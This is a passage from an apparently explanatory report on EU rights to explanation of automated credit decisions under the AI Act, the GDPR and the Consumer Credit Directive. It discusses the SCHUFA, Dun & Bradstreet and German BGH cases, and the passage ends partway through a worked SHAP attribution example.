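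The article itself mentions only that the deployer uses the system. Recital 93 adds that the information should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Hospes and colleagues recommend reading the article to include all this, and informing people before or when the system is used and again in the decision letter. For the heating loan, the bank could put a short notice on the application form and repeat it in the refusal. When a lender buys a score from an agency, the agency is the deployer and must give the notice, perhaps to someone who has never heard of the agency.

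### Exceptions and overlap with other EU law

Article 86(2) removes the right where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, provides for an exception or restriction. A plausible example is a law that forbids banks from revealing a suspicion of money laundering. Article 86(2) does not mention trade secrets.

Article 86(3) has more effect in practice because it limits Article 86 to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. EU consumer credit law has its own rules on explaining automated credit assessments, but commentators have mostly discussed the GDPR, which gives people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. They disagree on how much the GDPR right leaves for Article 86 to cover.

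Hospes and colleagues think that a person can use the rights under Article 86 and the GDPR side by side. They read Article 86 as displaced only by an identical right, and the GDPR does not expressly require an explanation of the system's role. They concede that the drafting history supports the opposite reading, because Article 86(3) replaced a statement in Parliament's version that the right applied regardless of the GDPR.

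In *Right to explanation*, Radtke concludes that Article 86 matters chiefly for explaining the role of the AI system, because the GDPR now largely covers the procedure and the main elements of a decision. He starts from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice confirmed that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of specific automated decisions. He also assumes that the GDPR right and Article 86 apply to much the same decisions. Kelder and Nizioł disagree with that assumption, because the GDPR provision covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They think Article 86 is mainly useful for decisions that people and systems make together.

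The words "only to the extent" fit Radtke's approach better than a full parallel right, but how much of Article 86 the GDPR displaces depends on how the bank made its decision. If the loan officer actually assessed the file, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 covers both parts of the explanation. If the officer signs whatever the system recommends, the GDPR probably applies, and Article 86 adds at most the role of the system. The bank cannot rely on the officer's review to avoid the GDPR and on the GDPR to avoid Article 86. The longer letter above would answer much of a request under either law.

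### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Omnibus made it unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which has no application date of its own and so follows the general date, 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the AI Service Desk's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 86. But Article 86 applies only if there is a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which makes the listed systems high-risk, does not apply until 2 December 2027.

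Most of the commentary is older than the amendment. Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86(1). The classification of Annex III systems had the same date at the time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Omnibus, keeps the general date and has no separate entry for Article 86.

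There is a reasonable argument that the right already applies. Annex III is not part of Chapter III, and anyone can check whether it lists credit scoring. The legislators also listed the provisions they wanted to postpone and left Article 86 out. The opposing argument is that a system cannot legally be high-risk until the classification rule in Article 6 applies. Until then, a provider cannot invoke the exemption in Article 6(3) either, and it does not have to give the bank the information needed for a good explanation.

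Article 111(2) makes the early date the weaker reading. It exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly, and because it limits when "this Regulation" applies, not just Chapter III, the exemption covers Article 86. Every system a bank can use today predates the December 2027 cut-off. If listed systems are already high-risk under Article 86, they are also high-risk under Article 111(2), which then exempts them. A court could avoid this result by reading "this Regulation" to mean only the postponed requirements, but that would depart from the text.

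On the literal reading, the applicant's position depends on the date of the refusal and on the history of the bank's system.

| Date of refusal | The bank's scoring system | Right under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | In service since March 2026 | Very doubtful |
| January 2028 | In service since March 2026, design unchanged | No |
| June 2028 | In service since March 2026, design significantly changed in February 2028 | Yes |
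| January 2028 | First on the market and in service after 2 December 2027 | Yes |

The second row shows the larger problem. If two banks each refuse an applicant on the same day in 2028, the applicants may have different rights because one bank's system is older, and neither applicant can easily find out how old that system is. Rights under the GDPR and credit law do not depend on these dates.

A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in two cases. In the first, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a mobile operator is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The Sofia court asked whether the customer may learn which algorithm produced the invoices, and whether a court may demand the source code. Billing does not obviously fall under any point of Annex III, so the Court of Justice may never decide in this case what the right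 includes. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the Court of Justice rejected a further set of questions in the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025, because the Sofia court had supplied too little information.

The other case is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare a report. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Sofia court asks how much explanation Article 86(1) requires, whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before its rules applied but still have effects. The answer to the last question could matter to borrowers whose loans or refusals date from before December 2027. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) said in May that neither case could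 yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had problems beyond timing.

### Complaints, fines and damages

If the bank ignores her request, the applicant can complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain, even if the decision did not affect them. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the complainant has no right under the Act to a ruling on her own case. The authority cannot use Article 85 to order the bank to lend.

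Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of certain listed duties. Hospes and colleagues found that Article 86 is not on the list. Article 26 is on it, so a bank that fails to tell applicants about its AI system risks a higher fine than one that tells them but refuses to explain its decision. When legislators amended the list in the AI Omnibus, they added the duty to share information under Article 25 but not Article 86.

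A breach can still have consequences. The reworded Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties or other measures for "any infringement" of the Act, and mentions administrative fines among the options. Each state can decide whether an unanswered request leads to a fine or only a warning, so a bank with branches in several countries could face different consequences in each.

The new Article 75c(4) is stricter but applies to few operators. It allows the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, to impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for infringing any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list, such as Article 86. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by that model's developer, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer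 is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider.

The bank in the example bought its system from an unrelated company, so it remains under the national supervisor. Even a bank that built a scoring system on its own general-purpose model would normally remain under that supervisor, because Article 75(1) makes an exception for financial institutions. But a technology company that screens job applicants with a hiring tool built on its own model could face the full fine if it refused to explain a rejection, while an employer that bought a similar tool elsewhere would face only what national law provides.

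The applicant may also be able to sue. Hospes and colleagues call Article 86 directly enforceable, but the Act has no rule on compensation like the one in the GDPR, so damages depend on national law. In Austria, for example, she would have to show that Article 86 exists to prevent the kind of loss she suffered. Her strongest argument would be that the bank's silence kept her from correcting an error and that she took a more expensive loan elsewhere. Article 110 also added the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. The AI Omnibus brought Article 110 into application on 27 July 2026.

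### What consumer groups, scholars and deployers expect

The European consumer federation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, wants the EU to strengthen it through guidelines. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks that people receive an explanation without having to request one whenever an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. BEUC also wants the guidelines to link Articles 86 and 85, so that people first obtain an explanation and then complain if it points to an infringement. The explanation should therefore help them recognise failures such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. BEUC cites a 2019 article on the GDPR by the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that the rights transparency serves determine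 what must be disclosed. For instance, people cannot use a right to correct errors unless they can see the errors.

Guidelines could help with deadlines, reasoned refusals and the meaning of "main elements". They could not create a general duty to explain every refusal, because Article 86 gives people a right to *obtain* an explanation, which Hospes and colleagues take to require a request. The Act's list of topics for Commission guidelines includes Article 26 but not Article 86. BEUC accepts that legislation may be necessary if guidelines are not enough. It also wants explanations to cover much more than the system's role and the main elements of one decision. A bank can tell an applicant which facts lowered her score, but it may not know how the software company checked its training data for bias.

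Demková's main criticism in MediaLaws is that Article 86 leaves out the provider, the company that built the system. She argues that deployers cannot explain a system's influence on their decisions without the provider's help, and that an officer alone could never tell whether an output came from discriminatory profiling. She would read the Act as requiring deployers to obtain enough information from providers and letting them ask whether a result might be unlawful. For public authorities, she supports this reading with their duty to give reasons under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A private bank has no such duty, so it should secure the provider's help in the purchase contract. The criticism is strongest for complex models, because a bank that uses a scorecard can read the reasons for a score from the table.

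Kelder is less pessimistic, although she sees little added value in Article 86 where the GDPR already applies. She suggests that some people might do better to ask a national court for the technical documentation, logs and instructions. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a written request in a dispute over a €12,000 loan. As Kelder notes, Article 86 has the advantage that a person can use it without going to court.

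Deployers worry about secrecy and cost. Hospes and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may expose trade secrets and so affect competition, but they expect the courts to rule out a blanket refusal on that ground, as the Court of Justice has done under the GDPR. EU Law Radar's comment on the Sofia insurance case describes the underlying difficulty. Courts could hardly use proprietary software if experts had to account for every calculation, but without that requirement the explanation would omit whatever the software licence keeps secret. A letter that gives the main reasons for one refusal avoids most of this conflict. Some risk remains for very simple models, because a competitor who collected enough letters stating exact points could rebuild much of a scorecard.

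How much work an explanation takes depends largely on when the bank prepares it. Explaining every refusal, as BEUC proposes, takes more work than answering the few people who ask. But a bank that records its reasons when it decides does not have to reconstruct them months later, when it may have replaced the model. Software can easily produce the part of the letter about the score. The officer's reasons for following the recommendation take more work, because the officer has to write them down.

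## The duty to explain under data protection and credit law

An applicant whom a bank refuses today gets little from the AI Act, because its high-risk rules do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. She has better prospects under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, and the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. The leading cases on explaining automated decisions were all decided under the GDPR, and most concern credit scores.

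### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation.

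The duty to explain comes from Article 15, on the right of access. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask whether an organisation uses automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". "At least in those cases", she can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and learn the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give the same information without a request, around the time it obtains the data.

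These duties bind the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For the heating loan, the bank is the controller. If a lender buys scores from a credit agency, the agency is the controller for calculating the score and the lender for using it.

The word "solely" is the main obstacle for the applicant in the example, because a loan officer read her file. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The bank's own statistics on how often its officers departed from the system's recommendations could settle whether they met this standard. Their review would look real if they departed from one recommendation in ten, but a court could well treat the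 system as having made the decision if the rate were one in five thousand.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, legal scholars disagreed about whether these provisions contain a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that they do not. The right to an explanation "of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is not binding, and legislators left it out of Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is a decision to explain. On this reading, people can learn how a system works in general but not why it produced a particular result. A bank could answer the applicant by saying that it considers income, debts and payment history.

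Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also from 2017, that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system is separate from explaining a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone who fully understands it and knows the inputs can work out the result. Anyone can do this by hand with the scorecard from the earlier example. The argument is of little practical help with a neural network, because no general description short enough to read would let the applicant work out her own score.

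### When a score is itself a decision

In Case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) first had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another relies on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private credit agency that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026).

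A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weighting, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

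The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision. The lender would have to explain the score but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision, provided that three conditions hold together:

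- There must be a decision. The CJEU read the term broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the court relied on a finding quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

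An agency that calculates a score therefore makes an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as merely preparatory.

The judgment also affects whether scoring is lawful. If scoring is an automated decision, it is lawful only under an exception in Article 22(2). An agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it needs either their consent or a law that authorises scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision on scores was enough, because it regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The law firm Michalsons notes that the Court of Justice sent this question back to Wiesbaden.

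The court also did not say how much influence amounts to drawing "strongly" on a score, or who has to prove it. It did not address a bank that runs its own scoring system, as in the heating loan. The applicant could argue that a score on which the officer draws strongly is a decision whether it comes from inside or outside the bank. But the court's main reason was the gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan, and there is no such gap when a single bank does both. For such a bank, it is safer to ask the older question of whether the officer's review was genuine.

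### What the controller must explain

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22, concerned a mobile phone operator's refusal to give a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, claiming a trade secret.

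In 2019, the Federal Administrative Court in Vienna found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK little more than that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The information also seemed inconsistent with the refusal, since it showed CK as having very good credit standing. The agency provided nothing further after the ruling, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it considered the duty fulfilled, so CK went back to court.

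A second Viennese court now had to determine exactly what the agency owed her, and appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list contained:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the agency to disclose this much.

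The court started with the word "meaningful". The different language versions stress that the information must be useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and the court held that these meanings complement each other. Article 12(1) also requires the information to be concise, easily accessible and in plain language. The court then considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people check whether their data are correct and lawfully used and, above all, to let them express their view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do that well without knowing the reasons for the decision.

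From this, the CJEU derived "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. The court thereby rejected the narrow reading of 2017. The controller must explain the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data to reach the result.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent the applicant the millions of parameters of its neural network would disclose the whole model without explaining the decision to her. The scorecard calculation, 700 − 60 − 40 − 16 = 584, is technically a formula too, but she can follow it with a few words about what each deduction stands for.

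The court gave one example of what might be sufficient. For profiling of this kind, a controller could tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. With the scorecard and a threshold of 620, the bank could write:

> Without the two late payments, your score would have been 644. If you had been in your job longer, it would have been 624. Either score would have been above our usual limit. Without your existing debts, your score would have been 600, still below the limit.

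The court left the national court to judge whether such a statement is enough in a given case. The statement would not be enough on its own if the applicant suspects that the late payments are someone else's, since she also needs to know which data the bank held about her. Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy of those data.

The words "actually applied" may matter more than the example. An explanation that sounds plausible but does not describe how the system reached its result would not satisfy them, so faithfulness is a legal requirement as well as a technical one. However, the court did not give CK the means to test an explanation herself against other people's scores. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court said the aim was to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

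### Germany's four judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest civil court, applied both judgments in four parallel cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the legal reasoning in the four is almost word-for-word identical. The official headnotes are in the first case, I ZR 227/25.

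Four people had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores and, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), also claimed their pre-trial legal costs. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of them a table of every score it had passed on in the past twelve months. For each score, the table gave a rating level, a probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each *data type*, which is a group of data such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year or length of credit history.

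*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a claimant who could learn little from his table. The probabilities reported for enquiries from the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no reason given in the letter. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's informative value. SCHUFA appealed to the BGH.

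The BGH requires claimants to show that the score actually affected them. SCHUFA won its appeals because the Dresden court had thought an actual effect irrelevant. Calculating the score is an automated decision, but it significantly affects a person only if a third party relies decisively on the score when it enters into, performs or ends a contract.

Claimants rarely know how a bank reached its decision, so the BGH made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The BGH based the presumption on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice.

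It also expressly departed from six higher regional courts that had required more of claimants. SCHUFA could not rely on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty is no evidence of how much weight a score carries in practice.

Suppose the heating-loan applicant had gone to a lender that buys its scores from an agency. It would be enough for her to show that the agency sent her score on 3 March and the lender refused her on 10 March. The agency could rebut this with evidence that the lender refuses everyone who has been in their job for less than two years, whatever their score.

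SCHUFA also calculates a general "base score", which in one case was 20.22%. It says it produces this figure only to inform the person concerned and does not send it to anyone else. The Dresden court has to establish whether that is true. If so, no third party can have relied on the score, and the right to an explanation does not cover it. That would be rather odd for consumers, who may get no explanation of the score that SCHUFA calculates specially for them.

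Where a score did count as a decision, the 2023 letters were not enough. Learning that SCHUFA rated her credit history somewhere between "++" and "--" does not help a reader much. SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighted the data types against each other. It must also address obvious oddities, such as widely differing scores for the same bank. It need not disclose a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

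The BGH also excluded the score's "informative value" from what Article 15(1)(h) requires a controller to explain, so the controller need not explain how scientifically sound the scoring model is. As a result, the applicant may be unable to demand under the GDPR the default rate of 12 in 100 that helps the loan officer interpret a score of 584.

The BGH also found both phrases in the Dresden order too vague, and sent the cases back so that the claimants can reword their requests. A future claimant would do better to ask how the agency rated each data type and how it weighted them against each other. The judgments do not settle how exact the answer must be. An agency might give percentages or rank the data types by importance. A ranking is less informative but would often be enough to show a person what to correct.

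SCHUFA presented the rulings as a success. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can get a full explanation only after the score has harmed them. She thinks this reduces the right of access from a way to control one's data to a way to limit damage. The wording of the duty partly supports her, since it applies "at least" to automated decisions under Article 22 and so leaves room for others. But people can still obtain and correct their data before they apply. They can't obtain the weighting in advance, so they don't know which corrections are worth the effort.

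A month before the rulings, Janal (2026) criticised the German civil courts in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* for carrying on largely as before despite the EU Court of Justice's judgments. The presumption addresses part of this criticism. The new hearings in Dresden will show how much claimants learn in practice.

SCHUFA has since replaced the scoring method at issue. Huertas says the change took place on 17 March 2026, and Hubrig says the new score uses twelve criteria. The old method's details are now mainly of historical interest, but the BGH interpreted the GDPR, which applies to the new score in the same way.

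### How a controller can claim a trade secret

German law used to protect scoring methods much more strongly. In 2014, under an earlier data protection act, the BGH treated the score formula, the general figures used in it, the weighting of its elements and the formation of comparison groups as trade secrets (Blasek, 2025). Those secrets took priority over the person's interest in transparency. In 2026, the BGH no longer accepted the general objection that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected secret, and even a genuine secret has no absolute protection.

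The procedure follows from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*:

1. The controller identifies the details it considers secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies only if it is secret, has commercial value for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it.
2. It gives the applicant the rest of the explanation. According to recital 63 of the GDPR, trade secrets may limit access but should not lead to a refusal of all information.
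3. It submits the allegedly secret details to the competent supervisory authority or court. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* stresses that the controller has to hand over the information itself, so a bare claim of secrecy is not enough.
4. The authority or court weighs the applicant's interests against the controller's. It can examine the material *in camera*, meaning without showing it to the applicant, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes.
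5. The authority or court determines how much the applicant may see, and the controller supplies it.

National law cannot replace this weighing with a fixed rule. Austrian law normally excluded access that would endanger a business secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Viennese expert wanted.

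Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that it is unclear when and how a controller should involve the authority. If a bank had to do so before answering each request, a single lender could overwhelm a small authority. It seems more workable for the bank to send the applicant what it can within the GDPR's one-month deadline and submit the rest to the authority or court once the applicant complains or sues. This is fair only if the applicant knows that something is missing. Article 12(4) of the GDPR already requires a controller that does not act on a request to give its reasons and mention the right to complain.

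In the heating loan case, the bank has to explain a decision that depends on the software company's secret. The bank cannot submit details it doesn't have, so the purchase contract should oblige the software company to supply them to an authority or court on request, and should not allow it to veto an explanation. The bank will rarely need to submit these details, because the explanation that the BGH requires, with criteria and relative weights, reveals much less than the formula does.

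### What other courts and authorities have required

The Austrian Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) also requires a concrete decision. In 2021, a man asked a credit agency for an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score in April 2019, as such companies do before letting a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The lower court thought it sufficient that the score generally determined how such companies proceed. The higher court overturned that judgment on 11 June 2026 because nobody had established whether the company had made any decision about this man or what effect it had on him.

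The two highest courts therefore agree that a mere possibility of harm is not enough. The German presumption would not necessarily have helped the Austrian claimant, because it also requires an unfavourable decision around the time of the enquiry. People who want to use the right later would do well to keep their refusal letters.

Data protection authorities have dealt with the simpler case of a bank that makes its own automated decisions. In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its algorithm had rejected a customer's online application for a credit card. The customer had a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked for the reasons, the bank described its scoring in general terms and refused to say what had counted against him. The commissioner expected the bank to state the data, the decisive factors and the specific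 reasons for the refusal. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 over similar complaints. Both authorities demanded an explanation of the individual case, and the Berlin commissioner did so before the Court of Justice had confirmed the right to one.

The outcome of disputes about work has depended on whether human involvement was real. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions that Uber had to explain. Uber also received a fine in 2026 over automated driver deactivations.

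The Amsterdam reasoning also applies to the loan officer, so a bank that wants to rely on the officer's review must be able to show what the officer looked at and that a different outcome was possible. The GDPR also gives the bank a stronger financial reason to answer than the AI Act does. Infringing people's rights under Articles 12 to 22 of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while the AI Act's list of fines omits Article 86.

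### The Consumer Credit Directive

For the heating loan, the new credit rules matter more than any of these cases. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This right allows the consumer to obtain an explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

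The word "involves" removes the GDPR's main obstacle, because the duty applies whether or not a loan officer read the file and however strongly the officer relied on the score. It also applies whether or not the software counts as an AI system, so a program that applies a few rules written by the bank's managers is covered if it processes the applicant's data to assess her creditworthiness.

| Right | Trigger | Duty-holder | Content of the explanation |
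|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects; includes a score on which another company draws strongly | The controller, such as the bank or the credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result; the significance and envisaged consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The creditor | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision |
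| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system, under the conditions set out in the previous section | The deployer | The role of the AI system in the decision and the decision's main elements |

Under all three provisions, a person has to ask for the explanation. The directive requires the lender to tell her about this right. A lender that rejects an application must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the decision. If the rejection is based on a credit database, the lender must tell her which one. An applicant who had never heard of the credit agency can then ask it for an explanation under the GDPR.

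The directive requires the explanation to be "clear and comprehensible", and its recitals mention the main variables. The longer refusal letter in the previous section covers most of this but does not mention risks. If the software company warns in its instructions that the score is less reliable for people who are new in their jobs, the bank should say so in the letter, because the applicant had been in her job for only fourteen months. This would also give her a good argument for a review.

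The directive also leaves a gap when a lender buys the score from an agency. Only the lender has to explain the assessment, but it may know as little about the agency's method as OQ's lender did. It can hardly meet that duty by pointing to the agency, so it needs the agency to supply the main reasons with each score.

The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it (Article 86(3)). For consumer loans, credit law requires an explanation of the automated processing and its effects on the decision, which seems to cover both the system's role and the decision's main elements. If so, Article 86 will add little for these loans after December 2027, even though credit scoring is commentators' most common example. The article remains useful for job applicants, students and others who face high-risk decisions not covered by a similar sector law.

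Because the new credit rules are in a directive, applicants rely on the national law that implements them, and details may differ between countries. Germany also used its implementing bill to regulate scoring, by adding section 37a to its Federal Data Protection Act. Hubrig reports that the section took effect on 20 November 2026. It responds to the question that the Court of Justice sent back to the Wiesbaden court in *SCHUFA*. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, supported the aim of legal certainty but wrote in February that the draft failed to achieve it. Among other things, it objected to an absolute ban on using address data. According to Pfitzer, new legislation also addresses the score's informative value, which the BGH had excluded from the GDPR right. German applicants may therefore learn more than they could under the GDPR alone.

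### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR alongside the proposal that became the AI Omnibus. The GDPR amendments are in a separate proposal that has not been adopted, so courts still apply the current Articles 15 and 22.

The Commission proposes to reword Article 22 so that it states when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. Under the current exception for contracts, an applicant can argue that an automated refusal is not "necessary" for a loan contract if a loan officer could have made the decision. Under the proposal, it would not matter whether a human could have made it. The bank could automate refusals more easily, but the applicant would keep her rights to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the decision. The right to an explanation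 would also still apply.

A second amendment could affect explanations more directly. It would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a patient did not have to give reasons for requesting his medical records, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. If the amendment passes, a bank might argue that an applicant who wants to sue over a refused loan is pursuing such a purpose. The argument should fail if she wants an explanation to contest the decision, since the Court identified that as the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h). It would be stronger against a claimant who wants only to collect material for a damages claim.

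## How explanation methods work

A bank that uses the simple scorecard can explain a score of 584 by reading the deductions from its table of points. A bank that uses a neural network has no such table, so it needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the output without making the model simpler. The courts have told banks what an explanation must achieve but not which method to use, and the methods can give quite different explanations for the same applicant.

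SHAP and LIME, the best-known methods, produce *feature attributions*, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. A lender can also avoid post-hoc methods by using a model that people can read.

### A model with two inputs

The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, income (I) and savings (S), each of which is 1 if adequate and 0 if not. The score is

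f(I, S) = 40 + 20I + 10S + 20IS

and the lender approves applicants who score at least 70. The last term is an *interaction*, because it adds 20 points only when income and savings are both adequate.

| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | Refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 40 + 10 = 50 | Refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 40 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 90 | Approval |

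The applicant has adequate income but inadequate savings, so she scores 60 and the lender refuses her. Adequate savings add 10 points if income is inadequate and 30 points if it is adequate. Because the model has no single value for savings, each explanation method must either calculate one in its own way or do without one.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the *Shapley value* from game theory, a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a *base value*, the average score in a comparison group.

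The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a comparison group and calculate its average score.
2. Set one input to the applicant's value for everyone in the group and note how the average changes. Do the same with the next input, until every input has the applicant's value.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average the changes that each input caused.

In the formula, M is the number of inputs, A is a set of inputs, and v(A) is the average score once the inputs in A have the applicant's values. The attribution for input i is

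φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

where the sum runs over every set A that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change that input i causes when the inputs in A already have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

Suppose the comparison group contains the four combinations in equal numbers. Its average score is (40 + 50 + 60 + 90) / 4 = 60. Setting everyone's income to 1 leaves scores of 60 and 90, which average 75. Setting everyone's savings to 0 leaves scores of 40 and 60, which average 50.

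| Order | Change from income | Change from savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 75 − 60 = +15 | 60 − 75 = −15 |
| Savings, then income | 60 − 50 = +10 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| Average | +12.5 | −12.5 |

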